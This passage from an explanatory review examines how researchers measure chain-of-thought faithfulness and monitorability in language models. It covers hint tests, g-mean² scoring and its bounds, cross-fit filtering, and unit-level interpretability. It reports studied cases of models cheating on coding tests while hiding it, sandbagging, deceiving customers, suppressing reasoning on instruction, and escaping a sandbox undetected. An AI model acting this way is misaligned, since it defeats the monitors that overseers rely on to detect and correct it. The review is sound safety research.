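Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledges hints least often in its thinking, but in its answers it acknowledges them far more often than DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale does. Young interprets the gap between thinking and answers as models suppressing what they acknowledge in private. For some models the gap may have a simpler explanation, because an answer that is little more than a letter has no room to mention a hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) calculates that someone reading only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases where the thinking acknowledges a misleading hint. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the thinking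 nor the answer acknowledges it.

One coarse ordering, with reasoning models above ordinary language models, looks fairly robust. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), reasoning models from three companies acknowledged hints more often overall than the best of seven ordinary language models, which rarely did so. The rates varied a lot between kinds of hint, however.

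### Cutting the reasoning short

A second family of tests alters the reasoning rather than the question. If a model would give the same answer whatever its reasoning said, the reasoning may only justify an answer the model had already reached. Lanham and colleagues tested this on a model with 175 billion parameters. In one test, they cut off the reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. In another, they added a mistake to one sentence and let the model continue from there.

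Lanham and colleagues gave a model a question in which 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of people own at least four. When they changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer to this question depended on the written steps.

They summarised each test as an area over a curve, which is roughly the average chance that the interference changes the answer. Higher values mean that the answer depends more on the text. Four of their eight tasks show the range:

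| Task | Cutting short | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA, logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy, school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing it made little difference. The benefit of reasoning therefore probably does not come from extra computing time or information hidden in the wording.

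Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often the answer changes when the model reasons first, which takes less computation to measure. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than every other size tested on six. They concluded that larger and more capable models give less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, and that a smaller model may be the better choice when faithfulness matters.

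That conclusion assumes that if the answer does not depend on this text, the text does not describe how the model got the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be wrong. A person who knows that 7 times 8 is 56 can correctly explain why, even though nothing in the explanation would change their answer. Lanham and colleagues also had no independent way to learn how the model actually reasoned.

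### Does the trend with size come from accuracy?

The comparison between model sizes is suspect because high accuracy both with and without reasoning forces the two sets of answers to agree, which pushes the measure towards "unfaithful" regardless of what the reasoning contains. On ARC Easy, the large model was right 96% of the time in both conditions. It was wrong on at most 4% of questions in each, so its answers must match on at least 92% of questions.

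Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models. In the Pythia family, faithfulness again rose with size and then fell, but it peaked at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In the Llama 2 family, faithfulness fell as size increased, starting from the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

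They also found a reason why very small models look unfaithful. Some of these models tend to choose a favourite letter whatever the question. A model that always answers A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so the measure treats it like a model that had made up its mind. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this with

normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers that stay the same with reasoning) / (share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled).

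After the correction, the small Pythia models looked more faithful, but accuracy now explained 74% of the variation in the score (R² = 0.74), up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues doubt that one model's reasoning is less faithful than another's just because it gets more questions right, and they advise against using this measure for faithfulness.

Their correction probably produces part of the correlation. Consider three imaginary models answering questions with four options:

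| Model | Same answer with reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

When the options are shuffled, a model that is always right picks the same letter only a quarter of the time, because it follows the correct option to its new position. This gives it the worst possible score, however faithful its reasoning is. So the 74% figure may overstate how much the original measure reflected accuracy. The original measure is still flawed, because it counts a preference for one letter as a settled answer, and high accuracy raises scores on both the original and corrected versions.

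Accuracy can also raise the faithfulness scores of capable models. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared automatic measures with human annotations of unfaithful reasoning. About 69% of the reasoning that annotators marked as unfaithful led to wrong answers. The paper scores each measure by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unfaithful case as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric they tried. A language model acting as judge scored 0.782.

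A model that makes fewer errors would therefore tend to look more faithful by these annotations and less faithful by Lanham and colleagues' measure. The annotations are also imperfect. People may be marking reasoning that looks bad, whether or not it reflects how the model got its answer, which is a problem Jacovi and Goldberg warned about in human judgement generally.

### Longer explanations and larger models

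Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, compared a much broader set of 75 models from 13 families. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation contained the new word. In one example, a model had to say whether a text about a man sweeping the ground implies that he is outdoors. When they added the word "greyish" to describe a building in the text, the model went from 99.8% confident that the text left this open to 93.8% confident that he was outdoors. Its explanation did not mention "greyish".

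The simplest score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, which has the same form as the score in the hint test. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, although the reader learns nothing about which words mattered. The hint test has the same weakness under the mention standard, since a model that always recited its prompt would count as acknowledging every hint.

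They therefore also count how often explanations mention words that made no difference. One way to combine the two rates is the correlation between a word's mattering and its appearing in the explanation. Repetition alone now earns nothing, but another difficulty appears, because the correlation depends on how many of the inserted words matter. In the invented example below, the correlations follow from a formula that Siegel and colleagues derive:

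| | Mentions words that matter | Mentions words that don't | Correlation if 1.4% of words matter | Correlation if 50% matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise model | 40% | 10% | 0.115 | 0.346 |
| Wordy model | 80% | 40% | 0.096 | 0.408 |

The concise model scores higher if few of the added words matter, and the wordy one scores higher if many do, even though neither has changed how it explains itself. The 1.4% figure was measured for one large model on one of the paper's datasets. An added word sways some models more easily than others, so the percentage would differ between models, and the correlation would not mean the same thing for all of them.

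To solve this problem, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of five lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plot the two rates for each length and call the area under the outline of the points F-AUROC. It runs from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones, and does not depend on how many words matter. If the two rows above came from one model following two instructions, that model would score 0.74. Of the scores in this section, F-AUROC is the most carefully designed to keep differences in verbosity from deciding the ranking.

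By this measure, larger models were more faithful within each family, and scores on every measure in the study improved with accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lanham and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the written reasoning) from explanatory faithfulness (whether the explanation reflects how the model decides). A larger model could easily depend less on its written reasoning and still describe its decisions better.

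The evidence for the upward trend is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which measures whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour, found that weak models explain themselves poorly but that size makes no consistent difference past a modest level of ability. In *Lie to Me*, the number of parameters a model uses per token accounted for only 7% of the variation in acknowledgement rates.

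Siegel and colleagues warn that their tasks required common sense, so an accurate model's real reasons for an answer are probably also reasons that people find convincing. Training a model to sound plausible could therefore make it more faithful on these tasks. The same training might make a model less faithful when it has reasons that people would disapprove of. A ranking based on ordinary questions may therefore fail in the cases that matter most for safety.

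### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. A short chain of thought has to leave out most of what happens in a network with billions of weights. One that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete but not false, and the test counts both incomplete and false texts as unfaithful.

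They first repeated the test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it labelled at least 80% of the cases unfaithful in every setting. They then applied other faithfulness tests to the reasoning that had failed. Replacing this reasoning with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and hint. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

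Zaman and Srivastava next generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* responses that follow the hint also acknowledges it. With the professor hint, this probability reached about 0.9 at *k* = 16 for Google's gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With hints given as attached data or marks beside the answer, it hardly rose with more attempts. They take the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because extra attempts would not help a model whose reasoning was truly unfaithful.

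This argument is weaker than it looks, because the probability of at least one success can never fall as the number of attempts grows. If a model acknowledged the hint in 13% of its responses, independently each time, it would have a 0.89 probability of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. At 0.1%, the probability would be 0.016 and the curve would look flat. Zaman and Srivastava answer the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that chance alone should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but different starting rates are enough to produce very different curves. Also, someone who relies on a chain of thought usually has only one response to read.

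Their most interesting experiment separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)
indirect effect = *p*(original question, hinted reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning).

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and attached it to the question with the hint removed. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three models on every task. The direct effect was significantly larger for gemma-3-4b-it on two of the three tasks, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two. So models can fail the hint test at similar rates and still differ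 in how much their reasoning contributes to their answers.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats an unmentioned hint as a sign that the prompt affected the answer through a shortcut that bypassed the reasoning, as when the answer changes while the reasoning stays almost the same. The indirect effect shows that an unmentioned hint can also work through the reasoning, but the reasoning may still misrepresent why the model chose its answer. For example, if a model invented a chemical argument for B because a professor had chosen B, the argument would raise the probability of B in the same way. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of causal faithfulness but little evidence about explanatory faithfulness.

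Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a chain of thought can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, which seems right. Young calls their conclusion complementary to the distinction between mention and dependence. Zaman and Srivastava's results also show that grading can be unreliable. Their language-model judge agreed with their manual labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When acknowledgements are rare, overall agreement can be high even if the judge is bad at finding them. When they repeated the other faithfulness tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, their findings did not change.

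They recommend treating the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence, and using it alongside other tests of faithfulness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questions whether complete faithfulness is the right goal. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that most safety analyses may not need a record of every step behind an answer. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that models use for planning and memory. That scratchpad could reveal a great deal about a complicated task even if the same model often fails to mention a professor's hint.

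## Does measuring what a monitor can detect give a fairer comparison?

A company that runs an AI agent may only need to know whether the agent cheated, or followed a tip it should have ignored. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) therefore measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, which reads the chain of thought, the model's actions and answers, or both.

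*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) agrees with METR that safety monitoring does not require complete faithfulness, and adds that complete faithfulness is hard or even impossible to measure. It describes a hypothetical model that does a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 because it knows the answer. The model's reasoning is not fully faithful, but a monitor that also knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. Monitoring fails when the written reasoning leaves out something the monitor needs, or includes it in a form the monitor can't understand.

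Monitorability is easier to measure than transparency, partly because it is narrower. A monitor can detect that a model used a leaked answer without revealing how the model would have solved the problem otherwise. A monitorability score measures how reliably one monitor can answer one question about a model, which is only a small part of understanding how the model produces its outputs.

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds:

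- *Intervention evaluations* change something in the model's input or surroundings, for instance by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change affected the answer.
- *Process evaluations* use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
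- *Outcome-property evaluations* use behaviour that researchers can check independently. For example, they can check whether a model cheated on an impossible coding task, and then test whether the monitor could tell from its reasoning.

### Why not use F1?

A monitor can miss cases of the behaviour or raise false alarms. Its true positive rate is the share of real cases that it flags, and its true negative rate is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A common summary, F1, combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

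F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate).

Precision depends on how common the behaviour is, which makes F1 misleading for comparing models. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of dishonest runs and 99% of honest runs for each of two models, but one model cheats in half of its runs and the other in 1%. In 10,000 runs of the second model, the monitor flags 99 of the 100 dishonest runs and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so half of its flags are wrong.

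| | Cheats in 50% of runs | Cheats in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| True negative rate | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| g-mean² | 0.98 | 0.98 |

F1 makes the more honest model look much harder to monitor. OpenAI's metric, g-mean², avoids this. Its basic form is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

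F1 is still useful to someone who has to investigate every alarm and wants to know if half of them will be false. G-mean² is unaffected by how often a model cheats only if the monitor's two rates stay the same as cheating becomes rarer. Training might remove a model's obvious cheating and leave the cases that are hardest to spot. The model's g-mean² would then fall, even if its reasoning had become no harder to read.

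### Which answers did the hint cause?

Intervention evaluations need a more complicated score, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Researchers run the model many times on the same question, with and without the hint. Let *p*₁ be how often it gives the hinted answer with the hint, and *p*₀ how often it does so without the hint. Then

R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint could have caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, give the full formula:

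g-mean² = min(1, T / R) × √(N₁ × N₀).

T is the share of hinted answers in runs with the hint for which the monitor detects the hint's influence. N₁ is the monitor's true negative rate when the model saw the hint but gave a different answer, and N₀ is its true negative rate when there was no hint. Dividing by R means a model doesn't lose points for failing to mention the hint when it would have given the same answer without it.

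Here are two imaginary models whose reasoning the monitor flags equally often:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the hinted answer with the hint, *p*₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gives the hinted answer without it, *p*₀ | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Share the hint must have caused, R | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Share flagged, T | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| T / R | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| True negative rates, N₁ and N₀ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
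| g-mean² | 0.71 | 0.48 |

The whole gap comes from how the models answer without a hint, but it could still reflect a real difference in their reasoning. The hint caused at least 60 of model A's 100 hinted answers and at least 90 of model B's. If all 45 flags fall on answers that the hint caused, the monitor catches a larger share of those answers for model A.

But nobody knows where the flags fall. Up to 40 of model A's hinted answers are ones it would have given anyway, and the monitor may have flagged all 40. That would leave only 5 flags for the 60 answers that the hint caused. Fu and colleagues prove that the true detection rate lies between

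max(0, (T + R − 1) / R) and min(1, T / R).

This gives 8% to 75% for model A and 39% to 50% for model B. Using the lower limit instead of the upper one in the formula changes the scores to 0.08 and 0.37, which reverses the ranking. Running the models more times would not narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty does not come from sampling. Fu and colleagues report that the OpenAI researchers who proposed the score published equivalent limits in October 2026.

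The gap between 0.71 and 0.48 is therefore not good evidence that model A is more transparent. The two limits are equal when *p*₀ is zero, so researchers can largely avoid the problem by choosing hinted answers that neither model would give on its own. Hints that point to the correct answer are especially risky because *p*₀ is then the model's accuracy without the hint, so a more accurate model gets a larger upward correction.

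The correction also changes the score a monitor gets by guessing. A monitor that flips a coin without reading anything would score 0.42 on model A and 0.28 on model B. As with normalised AOPC, equal scores for two models do not necessarily mean that their explanations are equally informative.

### The monitor and the amount of reasoning

OpenAI compared its own reasoning models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. It found most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable, and in almost every setting a monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with only actions and answers. Results varied between tests, and monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can tell that a model changed an ethical judgement to please the user.

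The scores also depend on how long a model thinks. Many reasoning models have a setting for reasoning effort, and at higher settings they write more and are usually easier to monitor. Each model therefore has a range of scores, and one model could score higher than another at low effort but lower at high effort.

To separate the effect of reasoning effort from that of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100 and compared them at equal levels of capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a large model at low reasoning effort while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation needed to run the small model this way a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, so the results are better evidence for the general tendency than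 for the order of any two neighbouring sizes.

The result also depends on the monitor. When OpenAI gave different monitors the same outputs from GPT-5 Thinking, larger and more capable monitors generally detected more, and reasoning monitors improved with more effort. OpenAI therefore calls monitorability a "two-sided property". This fits the measurements better than the definition in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which treats monitorability as intrinsic to the model and independent of the monitor's abilities, even though the paper calculates g-mean² with a particular monitor.

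Using the same monitor for every model is better than using a different one for each, but that monitor may still interpret one model's style of reasoning more accurately than another's. A ranking that holds under several quite different monitors would be much more convincing.

Researchers can also get more information out of a model by asking follow-up questions, such as whether it used the hint in a meaningful way. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this generally improved monitorability, especially at low reasoning effort. The gain came more from the reasoning the models wrote before answering the follow-up than from the answers themselves. A model may therefore score low partly because researchers asked it too few questions.

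### When a model shows too little of the behaviour

If a hint never changes a model's answers, a monitor has nothing to detect. OpenAI originally left out questions where the estimated effect of the intervention was zero or negative. But this filter still keeps about half of the questions where the intervention has no real effect, because chance makes their estimates positive.

Guan and colleagues found that this had distorted one of their own results, in a test of sandbagging (deliberately answering wrongly to hide one's abilities). Late in a training run, g-mean² appeared to drop, as if the model had begun to sandbag without revealing it in its reasoning. On inspection, many of the wrong answers were to questions where the intervention had little effect, and they often differed from the wrong answer the prompt had suggested. The model was probably making ordinary mistakes, and the monitor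 was being marked down for not detecting sandbagging in them.

Their April 2026 release, which includes most of the datasets and the code for calculating g-mean², introduced a stricter procedure called cross-fit filtering:

1. Run the model 30 times on each question with the intervention and 30 times without it.
2. Use 18 runs of each kind to estimate the effect, and keep the question only if the estimate is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
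3. Calculate the score from the remaining 12 runs of each kind, provided that they also show a positive effect.
4. Report no score if too few questions remain. The threshold is 10%.

Steps 2 and 3 use separate runs because a question may pass the filter by luck, and scoring it on the same runs would then make the intervention's effect look larger than it is. Under the new procedure, the late part of the training run has no score, and the apparent drop disappears.

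This makes individual scores more reliable, but two models can still be scored on different questions, as in Young's hint test. If every question had the rates in the example above, about half of model A's questions would pass the filter, compared with more than nine in ten of model B's. Scoring both models only on questions that pass for both would be fairer, though it could leave few questions.

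### Comparing two models at similar lengths

Reflection, an American AI company, applied these methods to Beam, its first open-weight model, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It compared Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model it considered similar in size, and tested each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same frontier model monitored both. Because longer outputs are often more monitorable, Reflection compared scores at similar output lengths.

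| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Identifying solution steps | About equal |
| Using a planted answer in encoded form | About equal |
| Using a planted answer on GPQA science questions | Beam higher, with wide error margins |
| Deferring to an authority's answer | Beam about 0.90, GLM 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Changing an ethical judgement to agree with the user | Both low |
| Sandbagging | Beam high, GLM has no score |

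The models differ most clearly on deference. Matching the lengths makes it unlikely that this gap arose only because Beam wrote more, but it doesn't rule out the problem with *p*₀. If the monitor flagged both models equally often, R would have to be about 1.6 times as large for GLM as for Beam to produce a gap of this size. That is possible, so reporting *p*₀, *p*₁ and Fu and colleagues' lower limit alongside each score would make the comparison stronger.

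GLM has no sandbagging score because the interventions rarely made it sandbag, which most people would count in its favour. Beam has a high score because it did sandbag and the monitor noticed. Averaging each model's available scores would therefore give Beam credit for a test that GLM missed because it behaved better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* sensibly lists the tests separately.

Whether researchers should match lengths is also debatable. If one model writes detailed reasoning and another writes a few lines, users will learn more from the first, and matching lengths hides this advantage. A customer choosing between two models would want to compare them at the settings the customer plans to use. Matching lengths is more useful for testing whether one model reveals more in the same amount of text.

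### Newer models and indirect measures

The strongest recent evidence of a difference between models concerns GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026. In Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI acknowledges a decrease in monitorability compared with its earlier models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) describes the reported decrease as substantial. Comparing models from the same developer avoids some of the difficulties of comparing models from rival companies.

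OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, studies two indirect measures:

- *No-CoT capability* is how well a model performs without writing any reasoning. A model that can solve hard problems this way has less need to write down anything a monitor could read.
- *CoT controllability* is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain. A model with more control might be able to leave out what a monitor is looking for.

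OpenAI found that no-CoT capability improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction by the base model. Controllability can rise with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence that perplexity and no-CoT capability are strongly correlated.

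The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found large differences in what models can do without written reasoning (no-CoT capability). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's December study, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but small errors in them are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

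Still, the gap measures what Astra can do without writing, which doesn't tell us what it leaves out when it does write. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to. A model with a high no-CoT capability may therefore be easy to monitor in ordinary use. Conversely, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where monitoring failed even though the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer.

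Controllability has also changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that they followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. By December, according to 凤凰网, the newer models AISI tested were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do this consistently over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in normal use.

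It is less clear how well controllability predicts monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) measured both in 12 models and found that the correlation between them depended on the kind of instruction and on the monitorability evaluation. Ranking models by controllability could therefore give a different order from ranking them by monitorability, depending on the tests used.

In the AISI study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They define a monitorable agent as one that monitors can catch when it does something undesirable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

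One of AISI's tests measured whether models could leave a simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can do. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, running with its safeguards off, succeeded in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models succeeded in less than 15%, and a newer unnamed model succeeded in 32%.

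These percentages leave out runs where the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it left the sandbox undetected in about 16% of all runs. A model that never refused and succeeded in 32% of its attempts would get out undetected twice as often, despite having the better score. Success also requires technical skill, so a clumsy model gets caught more easily without being easier to understand. This test is evidence about the risk of relying on an action monitor, but only weak evidence about transparency.

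The direct evaluations and the no-CoT results both suggest that Astra's reasoning is a less dependable guide to its behaviour than the reasoning of OpenAI's earlier models is to theirs. They measure different things and probably have different flaws, so Cronbach and Meehl would count their agreement as evidence of validity. This agreement does not support a precise ranking of all current models.

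### Do looped models hide more of their reasoning?

Astra's lower monitorability may be due to its architecture. Some commentators have speculated that Astra is a looped model. Such a model passes each token through the same layers several times, rather than once like an ordinary language model, so it can do more computation internally before writing anything.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance. Researchers can change the number of loops in these models without retraining them. The team ran models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters at 4 loops (the default), 6 loops and 8 loops. Each model's weights stayed the same across the three settings, and the team scored only questions on which the cue had a positive effect at every setting. This removes many of the confounding factors in comparisons between unrelated models.

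The eight tasks added either a suggested answer or an extra condition to each question. The largest declines came when the prompt also told the model not to mention this information. For the smaller model, the scores were:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores changed little when the monitor read the reasoning. Changes in accuracy did not explain the results, since they correlated only weakly with changes in monitorability (−0.126). Wang and colleagues then compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that looped models were systematically less monitorable.

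Some features of the study limit its precision. Its score, min(1, T / R), leaves out the true negative rates, so it doesn't penalise false alarms. The suggested answers were also correct, so *p*₀ reflects accuracy. Each question had only four runs, so the estimated effect of a cue could change only in steps of 25 percentage points. Many questions may have seemed to show an effect by chance, which is the problem that cross-fit filtering addresses. The fall on logic is large enough to take seriously, but these results can't establish whether loops explain it in a model as large as Astra.

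### If training can raise the score

Developers can also train models to be more monitorable. Anwar and colleagues do this by rewarding reasoning that makes a model's output easier to predict. For each prompt, the model makes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. Ignoring some refinements, the reward for an attempt is

(1 / L) × [log P(output, given its own reasoning) − log(average P(output, given each attempt's reasoning))],

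where L is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from a typical attempt. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, because the model might otherwise develop a private code. It uses no feedback from a monitor.

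In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a model that had already learned in training to cheat on programming tests without revealing it in its reasoning. They also trained a comparison model, rewarding it only for writing more. The g-mean² figures below can be calculated from the two columns before them.

| Model | Reasoning length, tokens | Runs with cheating | Cheating detected | False alarms | g-mean² |
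|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53 | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Rewarded for length | 233 | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.04 |
| Rewarded for informative reasoning | 237 | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

Length explains little of the gain. In another experiment, the model had learned to deny product defects to customers while hiding its strategy. Training raised the share of deceptive responses that the monitor detected from 39.5% to 93.1% and cut the rate of denials from 55.6% to 24.5%. Both models misbehaved less after training, so the monitor had fewer and different cases to detect. Part of the improvement in detection may come from which cases remained.

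A score can still be useful for ranking models even if training can raise it, because training could make a model more transparent, and a valid metric should detect that. But it matters whether the score rises because the reasoning has become more informative or for some other reason. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, for example, raised comprehensiveness without changing the explanations people would see.

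Anwar and colleagues provide some evidence that the improvement is real. The gains remained when they removed copies of the final answer from the reasoning. On the programming and customer-service tasks, the reasoning influenced the output more after training and matched the output more often. Before training, for example, the programming model often described a general solution and then wrote code that worked only for the known tests. On three safety benchmarks, the reasoning's influence did not increase, but monitors still became better at predicting whether the model's response would be safe.

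Fu and colleagues trained models more directly for this kind of evaluation, using paired prompts with and without an intervention. Both the upper and lower scores generally improved, but not always together. On logic questions with a suggested answer, one method raised the upper score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, by 12.45 points but reduced its lower score by 6.22. Reporting only the usual score would suggest a clear improvement that may not exist.

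The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when one developer has trained its model on something close to the evaluation and another has not. Training could reward a model for mentioning hints and leave it just as hard to monitor when it deceives people in other ways. Its score would then mean something different from the same score for a model without that training. Anwar and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because it does not use labels for particular kinds of misbehaviour, but they have not yet established how well its gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. To compare two companies' models, an outside evaluator could choose the interventions and monitors after both companies had finished training.

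## Can measurements of a model's internal parts rank models?

A monitor can detect only what a model writes or does. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, tries to get past this limit by examining the network's parts. Researchers have scored whole models in three main ways: by counting the parts that match a concept people have a word for, by testing how well people can tell what a part responds to, and by measuring how much of the network a task needs.

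### Matching units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, ranked image classifiers by how many concepts their units detect. A unit is one channel of a layer, and it produces a map of how strongly it responds to each part of an image. For every unit in a layer, the method works like this:

1. Run the network on images whose pixels people have labelled with about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and horses.
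2. Mark the places where the unit's response is in its top 0.5%.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either marked or labelled.
4. Call the unit a detector for the concept with the highest ratio, provided that the ratio is above 0.04.

The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector. The threshold is lenient. If a unit marks 100 pixels and a concept covers 100, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough. But Bau and colleagues report that the order of networks, from most concepts to fewest, was ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet at other thresholds too. Copies of AlexNet trained from different random starting values also got similar scores.

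In one experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. If the next step of the network reverses the mixing, the outputs stay exactly the same, yet the mixed layer detected 80% fewer concepts. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a separate quality from the ability to classify. The mixed version is harder to read unit by unit, but anyone who knew how the units had been mixed could undo it and learn just as much as from the original. The score measures how well concepts line up with single units, so a network that stores clear concepts in combinations of units will score badly.

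The count also depends on the layer's width. Widening the last layer of an AlexNet from 256 units to 768 produced many more detected concepts at about the same accuracy. Using the share of units instead of a count would not solve this. Going up to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts, so the widest layers would tend to look worst.

A network's score also depends on the list of concepts, because a unit that detects something real but unlisted adds nothing to the score. In AlexNet's first layer, human raters found 57 of 96 units interpretable, but the automatic labels described only 37% of those 57 well, because the list has too few simple colours and textures.

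### Asking people what activates a unit

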